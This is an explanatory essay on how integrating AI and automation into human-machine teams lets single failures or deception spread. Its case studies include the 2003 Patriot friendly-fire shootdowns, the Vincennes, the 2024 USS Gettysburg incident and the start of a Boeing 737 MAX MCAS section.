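# How deeper AI integration in human-machine teams changes vulnerability to single failures and deception

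## Human-machine teams and how one error spreads through them

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a task, each depending on what the others report or do. Examples include two pilots and an autopilot, a ship's bridge officers and their electronic chart, an air-defence crew and the software that labels its radar contacts, and a cell of intelligence analysts with a language model. Machines in such teams used to display readings and hold settings. Increasingly they also interpret, recommend and act, and people arrange their own work around the results. Designers want this deeper integration because it promises speed and accuracy, but it also means that one bad output, or one false signal deliberately fed to a sensor, can reach more people and affect more decisions before anyone checks it.

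A single failure is a fault in one component, data source or judgement. Deception is false information that somebody plants to make a machine, a person or both act wrongly. If an AI invents a fact by accident, that counts as a failure rather than deception.

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define teaming as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective by interacting and communicating. They distinguish it from human-machine interaction, where a person makes the decisions and operates the machine through an interface, and from autonomous systems, which run with little human involvement. These categories overlap, and how errors spread depends less on the category than on who relies on whom.

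A driver using a navigation app is an everyday example of a human-machine team. The driver enters a destination, the app picks a route and announces the turns, and each depends on the other. If the app's map still shows a bridge that closed last week, the driver heads for the bridge. Usually the result is no worse than a detour, because the driver can see the barrier across the road. The barrier is an independent check, one that does not rely on the data, software or judgement it is checking. A passenger who opens the same app on a second phone adds no such check, since both phones use the same map.

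### Three kinds of automation, three ways to fail

One car can contain all three kinds of automation that matter here. Cruise control is rule-based. If the car is below the set speed, the system adds power, and the same input always gives the same output. It goes wrong when a sensor gives a false reading or when it applies the rule in a situation the rule's author never considered. Afterwards, an engineer can read the rule and find the fault.

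A camera that reads speed-limit signs relies on a learned classifier. A training process adjusted the software on labelled pictures until its answers mostly matched the labels, so nobody had to write down what a "60" looks like. The classifier tends to fail on inputs unlike the training pictures, such as a sign half covered by snow, and good average accuracy can hide a high error rate on one type of sign.

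A language-model assistant writes text in answer to a request. It typically fails by giving a false answer that reads just like a correct one. For example, a driver who asks for a charging station might get the address of one that does not exist.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, list questions that bring out these differences. One is how constant the response is when the same input is repeated. Language models randomise their output by design, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an error. Another is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Even a simple rule can be too sensitive. For example, a light that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker whenever the reading hovers around 50%. Attacks on learned systems exploit a similar weakness, using small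 alterations to the input to flip the answer. Larwood and colleagues also ask whether performance declines gracefully at the edge of the conditions the system was built for, and whether the system reports how uncertain its output is. They note that techniques for reporting uncertainty exist, but AI systems routinely lack them.

### Coupling

Whether any of these errors spreads depends on coupling, which is how directly and quickly the output of one part of a system drives the next, and how little slack there is to stop in between. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea central to the study of accidents in a 1984 book. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the features of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little to spare. Any buffer must be designed in, whereas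 people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise one. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book on a US patient-safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it starts.

Perrow distinguished coupling from interactive complexity, the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways no designer foresaw. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, quotes the book's example of two failures that together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so a break is easy to understand but still lets the water through.

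The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had both properties. Four failures coincided, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Perrow argues that the operators would have easily handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced indications that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. That person had not spent those two hours reasoning from the misleading indications, and was probably the closest the control room had to an independent check.

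Perrow concluded that complex, tightly coupled systems will have such accidents however hard people try, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, puts more trust in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. Perrow also concedes that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were large avoidable mistakes, not examples of his theory. The full theory therefore covers a rare kind of accident, but the part about tight coupling applies more widely. A single failure that spreads through a crew looks more like the dam than like Three Mile Island, because the fault is easy to understand once someone sees it and there is no slack between the fault and its consequences.

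AI often tightens coupling by removing a delay. When an officer copied a position from a radio message onto a paper chart, it took a minute, and the officer saw the number while copying it. A data link saves that minute but also removes the step in which a person sees the number. Designers can also loosen coupling. Perrow's example is air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow routes restore some slack between aircraft.

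### What automation leaves to people

Having a person in charge who can step in is a less reliable safeguard than people usually assume. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something has already gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than an ordinary shift does, but the operator now has less, because manual skill and working knowledge both fade without use.

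The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Before automation, operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and makes decisions with minimal information.

Watching the machine does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot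 check in real time whether it is deciding correctly and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which is why Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task".

Good automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A controller that trips with a loud alarm does this, but a language model's false paragraph is hard to spot because it has the same even tone as the true ones around it.

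Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response because a human cannot step in to rescue the process. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, in Bainbridge's view they should not build the process. Much of the paper's evidence is old and some is anecdotal, but its argument about checking a faster and better-informed machine does not depend on when it was written. The argument applies more strongly to systems whose reasoning nobody can read as a set of rules.

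### Automation bias and the worth of a human check

Even an alert and skilled operator, unlike Bainbridge's bored and out-of-practice one, can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss or discount evidence against it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. They attribute the bias to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training.

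Their example of organisational blindness is the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that used no AI led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty. An error's reach is the number of people, units or decisions it affects, and this system's errors reached 736 defendants.

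A human check catches fewer errors when the machine's answer sways the checker. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases and a person reviews every answer. If the person judges independently and misses 10% of the errors, 0.5% of all cases end in an uncorrected error. If the person instead sees the AI's answer first, finds it plausible, and misses 60% of the errors, that share rises to 3%. In 10,000 cases, that is 300 uncorrected errors instead of 50. To get back to 50 with the same 60% miss rate, the AI's error rate would have to drop to about 0.8%.

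An upgrade to the AI can even leave the team worse off. In a hypothetical case, the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but people relax and miss 30% of its errors instead of 10%. Uncaught errors then rise from 0.5% to 0.6% of the AI's outputs. Experiments have measured the real effect by deliberately giving people wrong machine advice.

This calculation leaves out that people also overrule correct answers, which weakens the case for an independent reviewer. If the independent reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the AI's correct answers, that adds 1.9 percentage points of new errors, for a total of 2.4%. With a swayed reviewer who never rejects a correct answer, the total stays at 3%. Independence then reduces errors by a fifth rather than sixfold, and the advantage would disappear if the independent reviewer rejected slightly more correct answers. Independence is most valuable where missing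 an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer, as with a missile launch.

The standard remedy is for reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer, as Adam Stein recommends in slides for the risk-assessment conference PSAM 18. This takes time. Bainbridge reports a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. A team that adopts AI to save time will be tempted to skip forming its own view first, the step that keeps the check independent.

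### Backups that fail together

Engineers guard against a single failure by adding a backup. If two parts fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances, so two parts that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing have a one-in-a-million chance of both failing. Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, call the idea that backups can meet any reliability target an illusion, because real parts are never completely independent. For example, two light bulbs go dark together when the power fails. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all four engines in rough seas off Norway, with 1,373 people aboard, because lubricating-oil pressure had dropped in all of them.

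In a common-cause failure, several parts that should back each other up fail together because they share a flaw or an input. Marvin Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, separates the reason an item failed from the reason several failed at once. To find the second reason, Rausand advises looking for what the items have in common: design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For example, if two pressure sensors share a single tap and solids plug it, both fail to detect the high pressure.

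The beta-factor model puts a number on the problem. Let p be the chance that one part fails, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. Both parts fail if the shared cause strikes, with chance βp, or if each fails for reasons of its own, with chance (1 − β)p apiece. As a close approximation for small p:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the separate term is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third identical part nearly eliminates the separate term but leaves the shared term unchanged, so the chance that all three fail is still about 0.0010. Keeping two parts and cutting β to 0.01 lowers the chance that both fail to about 0.0002.

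A value like 0.1 can come from the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which has about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. Rausand reports that the checklist gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors, so the example is at the top of the range. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every part or none, never two out of three. These β values are also for hardware. Signoret and Leroy write that software errors are tending to overtake human factors as a source of common-cause failure, and that no really effective method models hardware, people and software together. In the extreme case, two copies of one rule-based program with the same input share every flaw in the program, so for those flaws β is 1 and the backup gives no protection. A human checker who reads only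 the AI's summary of the data is partly in the same position as that backup.

The analysis so far assumes that failures happen by chance. A deceiver chooses the target, and the obvious choice is whatever the backups share. For example, an attacker can spoof a receiver by sending a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real. If five displays take their position from that receiver, all five will show the same wrong position. An average failure rate is therefore of little use against deception. It is more useful to know whether the backups share an input and how hard that input is to falsify.

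### Many crews, one model

The reasoning about two backups also applies to a whole fleet, such as ten crews that face the same situation and each follow an AI that errs 5% of the time.

| | Ten models with independent errors | One model for all ten crews |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of crews in error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one crew errs | about 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten err together | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

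Each crew, examined alone, has the same 5% error rate in both columns. Which column is safer depends on the work. If a mistake by any one crew is a catastrophe, the shared model is safer, because errors occur on fewer days. If the crews are there to cover for one another, separate models are safer, because crews that share a model make the same mistakes at the same time. Real fleets fall between the columns, since crews meet different situations and separately built models still make some of the same mistakes.

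Researchers who study hiring and lending call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture." *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how much failures cluster by dividing the observed rate at which every model fails the same individual by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two crews share a model that fails 5% of the time, it fails both of them 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent failures, so the ratio is 20. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that decision-makers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone and no unusual shock occurs.

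*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against a quick analogy with crops and disputes that monoculture makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. Its argument concerns job applicants and borrowers, and does not affect the table above, which assumes only a shared model and a shared situation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For those tasks, a fleet could mix models without losing accuracy, though it would have to maintain and train for more than one.

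### Tracing a failure through the team

Calculations like these require knowing where errors enter and which checks they meet. Larwood and colleagues offer a way to work this out on paper while a system is still being designed. They build on a diagram in which the person and the machine each run a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), possibly at very different speeds. The analyst draws the two loops side by side and marks every arrow that crosses from one to the other. Each of these arrows is an exchange that enters the receiver's loop at the "observe" step. The analyst then takes a general list of ways an exchange can fail, adapts it to the job, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

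The questions on the list cover the machine's accuracy, constancy, stability and similar properties, and whether people use its output as the designer intended or misuse, abuse or disuse it.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented airport where an AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the queue, the AI displays a new landing sequence, and the controller looks at it. Larwood and colleagues find several ways this exchange could fail. The sequence may keep changing, or the controller may be unable to understand it or may take too long to do so.

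Suppose the controller cannot make sense of the AI's proposed sequence. The AI then fails to save the time it was meant to save. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI even when it is right, which is disuse. Or the controller may accept sequences without understanding them, which is misuse, and AI errors then reach the runway unchecked. The analysts find two possible causes. The traffic data may be at the edge of what the designers planned for, or the scheduler may reshuffle the queue after tiny changes in its input. Each cause has its own remedy. A warning could appear when conditions approach the edge of what the designers planned for, although detecting that edge may be hard. Supervisors could also watch for controllers who accept an unusually high or low share of the AI's sequences.

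Downstream stages can reduce or amplify an error. A jumpy output does little harm if the next stage ignores small changes, as does a light that turns green above 52% and returns to red only below 48%. Two jumpy stages in a row may amplify the error. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for this last step, and their method yields paths without probabilities. It also starts from one person and one machine, so an analyst looking for common-cause failures has to add the second crew and the data source that both crews use.

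AI tools for actual air traffic control show why that effort is worthwhile. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists their known failures, including receiving false input, resolving one conflict in a way that creates another, and lacking information that the controller has. It also notes that controllers with such tools no longer have to simulate flight paths in their heads. This makes the controller's work easier, but it also removes the only picture of the traffic that did not come from the machine.

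### Four questions for every case

Accidents in cockpits, missile batteries and intelligence offices have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

- How far did the error reach? The answer is a count of people, units or decisions, including those that received the error and happened not to act on it.
- How fast did it travel? What matters is the time from the first wrong output to the first act that nobody could undo, set against the time a person needed to notice, understand and respond.
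- Were the checks independent of it? For each check, one asks what data, software or judgement it shared with the thing it was checking.
- What stopped it, or could have? The candidates are a monitor (a person or device that watches for signs that the system has gone wrong), an override (a person's ability to stop or reverse the machine in time to matter) and a fallback (the system or procedure that takes over once people have lost the normal one or no longer trust it).

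Claims that a safeguard could have stopped an error need care. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, and that no one checks the plants that had both conditions but no accident. A safeguard that would have stopped one error may have a poor record across all the days when nothing went wrong. Where such a record exists, it deserves more weight than hindsight.

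## Friendly fire by automated air defences: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

An air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether a radar track is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and much of their information about it comes from software. In the US Army's Patriot system, a few operators at a control station watch tracks that the computer has already labelled. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software was rule-based, and both shootdowns resulted from failures rather than deception.

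### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile shot down an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

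The symbol came from criteria in the Patriot computer, which programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The criteria were therefore so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The missing IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile, so a crew that saw the missile symbol and took the missing reply as further evidence was partly counting the same fact twice. The reply was missing because of a fault in the Tornado's transponder, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted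 this as a contributory factor, though a power failure could have silenced both modes through a common-cause failure.

An independent check would have had to come from outside the battery, but the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

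The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their exercises focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The Ministry of Defence calls this crew "fully trained", while FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and both may be true. The crew followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed, but it is hard for people to wait when they believe a missile is coming at them.

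### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

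On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado shootdown, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which detected an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Nathan White.

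US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account of the track, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In that account, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence coordination centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. The accounts disagree on whether the computer mislabelled an aircraft or tracked something that wasn't there. In both, a headquarters acted on an error it might have caught.

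The standby order had made it less likely that the system's label for a target would lead directly to a launch, but one ambiguous instruction undid that. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Thousands of friendly flights for every missile

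The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, which the board describes as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy. But the crews' operating method was suited to heavy missile attacks, in which most of what appears on the screen is hostile.

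Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, but those two were 18% of the eleven Patriot engagements. A low error rate per flight can therefore coexist with a high error rate per firing. These figures are rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot radar, others passed several, and two events are too few to establish a rate. The board estimated that Patriot units had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, and that even very unlikely failures could therefore lead to a shootdown.

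Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have distinguished friendly aircraft from others, but the board found that IFF Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that Patriot batteries could be very isolated on the battlefield because no links existed to combine their data with data from Navy ships and radar aircraft.

The case for trusting Patriot is that it worked against missiles. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. Hawley notes that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles arrived, because there would often have been too little time to ask permission to fire.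 The later record therefore does not show how much the stricter rule would have weakened missile defence.

### Hawley's argument about poorly trained crews

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If a confused or distracted operator does nothing, Patriot therefore fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

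Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or unclear situations, and adds that automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but changed this in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to direct each step. After that war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had described the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a member of the 2003 investigating team later said that it had predicted everything that happened.

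Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The reasoning is that operators change the outcome only if they can recognise a wrong label and have the time and information to act on their doubt. Otherwise they approve whatever the machine proposes, and the result is the same as it would be without them. The Tornado shootdown fits this description because people made the decision to fire, but nothing they based it on would have led them to a different answer from the computer's.

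Training does not explain everything. Even the best crew in the Army would have lacked the communications suite and the Mode 1 codes, and could have done little except wait. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles also contributed to the problem, because officers' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them had weakened during that time.

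Hawley also doubts that any amount of training would be enough. A Patriot general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's labels, but it did not substantially lengthen the training.

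### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's highly automated air-defence system, Aegis, connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army and Navy to show that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias. They describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. Aegis crews can set rules in advance for which contacts the system may engage by itself, and the captain usually decides whether to fire. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being close to all or nothing.

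The comparison is suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of the operating philosophy, because the services also differ in their missions and crew sizes. A battery cut off in Kuwait also had less help than a cruiser sailing with other ships. Kahn and colleagues conclude that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed but that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

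The best-known example is from 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain, who had only a few minutes to decide, that it was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship, and he believed them.

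In this case, the crew misreported data that the ship's system had recorded correctly. They might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their instruments more, whereas the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. The ship's displays contributed to the error because operators had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. Leaving the decision to a person protected against computer faults, but not against a colleague misreading correct data.

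### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on US jets. It was the air-defence command ship for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting Houthi forces in the Red Sea. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out.

The cruiser and the carrier's aircraft had trained together little. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the Gettysburg spent only seven with the group. It took no part in planning the air strikes of 21 December 2024, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

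According to Air Force Times, the strikes began at around 5 p.m. Universal Time. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg lost Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft report their positions to one another. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

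Several sources of information were impaired at once. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes failing to match replies to the tracks that the group's ships and aircraft shared. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The watch in the combat information centre was changing, and the people on duty did not know that IFF was down. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

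Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship was tracking a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Within a couple of minutes, the error had affected three aircraft and the six people in them. The first sign of trouble at the strike group's headquarters also came at 11:25, when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had labelled a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators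 found the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The engagements were about a minute apart, so the order would have had to come almost at once. No check or override saved the second crew, though their own flying and luck may have helped.

### What the Gettysburg's crew could have checked

The most useful check was whether IFF was working at all. Suppose a healthy system displays a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides half the replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile, so it is weak evidence of one. The crew could have tested the system on an aircraft they knew to be friendly, such as the radar plane overhead, although the test might have missed an intermittent fault.

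The cruiser's crew could also have asked the carrier how many of its aircraft were still in the air. This would have been an independent check because the count did not depend on the cruiser's radar, IFF or Link 16. Calling the unknown aircraft by radio was another such check, but some radio calls had already gone unanswered that night.

Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators had hindsight, as the Army's board did in 2003, and the crew had real drones and missiles to deal with. Still, the crew did not need more time at the moment of firing to get some of the missing information, because an outgoing watch can report a broken IFF set before any unknown track appears.

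| Fault | Kind | What the crew lost |
|---|---|---|
| IFF failed intermittently | Technical | The label marking the jets as friendly |
| Link 16 outages and faulty position data | Technical | The aircraft's own reports of where they were |
| Radar fault on the aircraft overhead | Technical | A second view of the sky |
| Incoming watch unaware of the IFF fault | Organisational | The reason to doubt a missing reply |
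| Ship left out of strike planning | Organisational | Knowledge of when the jets would return |
| Seven days of 45 with the group | Organisational | Practice at spotting each other's mistakes |
| No cease-fire order for almost five minutes | Organisational | A chance to stop further shots |

The software and organisational failures cannot be cleanly separated. Link 16 and IFF had been failing for weeks, partly because of software. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the organisation let the ship fight with them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame for not assessing the total risk that had built up in the group.

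Official summaries mainly blame people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, but does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, though the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy removed the captain from command. The Navy also spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, which suggests that human error was not the only cause.

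A cautious tradition did not remove automation bias either. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. People on the Gettysburg assumed that incomplete data were complete, which differs from the error on the Vincennes, where people misreported correct data.

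### Would a shared AI model repeat the error at every unit?

Militaries will probably give many units the same AI model, for the same reasons they already give them the same software. If the model labels one friendly jet a missile, every unit that runs it might make the same mistake.

Shared software puts the same flaw in many places, and a learned model would not prevent this. The strongest evidence is from the Gettysburg. A Navy officer quoted by The War Zone told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting. Patriot is a second example, since its over-broad missile criteria were generic rather than specific to one battery.

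A shared flaw leads to repeated shootdowns only if an input triggers it and the crew fails to catch the error each time. The Tornado appeared to be flying straight at the battery that shot it down. A battery some distance to the side, with identical software, would have tracked the aircraft on a crossing path and might well have classified it differently. On the Gettysburg, the software fault coincided with a watch change, a missing plan and a false belief that all the jets had landed.

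Suppose that 30 ships share a flaw that makes each one mislabel a friendly jet on one night in 100, and that crews catch nine of every ten errors. Each ship then fires wrongly about once in 1,000 nights, and the fleet about once in 33. That is a serious rate, but the accidents would come one at a time, and the Navy could correct the other 29 ships after the first.

Many units would make the same error at once only if they received the same misleading input together. Networks that share radar tracks make this more likely, because two ships may then run the same model on the same data. A deceiver could also look for a signal that fools one copy of the model and use it against all of them. Both dangers follow from how such systems work, but they remain conjecture for air defence. Patriot and Aegis used rules that engineers could read afterwards, and neither the 2003 shootdowns nor the Gettysburg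 shootdown in 2024 involved a learned model repeating one mistake at several units.

A more recent incident shows that people can blame automation for friendly fire before the evidence supports it. On 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced the losses while the cause was still under investigation. Three losses at once can suggest an automated system repeating an error, and within days New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked them to the dangers of AI and wrote that most opinion blamed a Patriot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.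 If so, the incident is not evidence about automated ground defences, let alone about a shared model.

One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can reach every unit, but the correction can also carry errors. The order to put Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down was a correction of this kind. It left batteries in automatic mode, and a later instruction led one to shoot down the F/A-18.

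## The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor with control of the aircraft

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move a flight control by itself, and the pilots had to notice and undo any mistake. On Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. As with Patriot, the software followed fixed rules, and nobody was trying to deceive it.

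### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the engines and their new housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing wrote MCAS to counter this by pushing the nose down.

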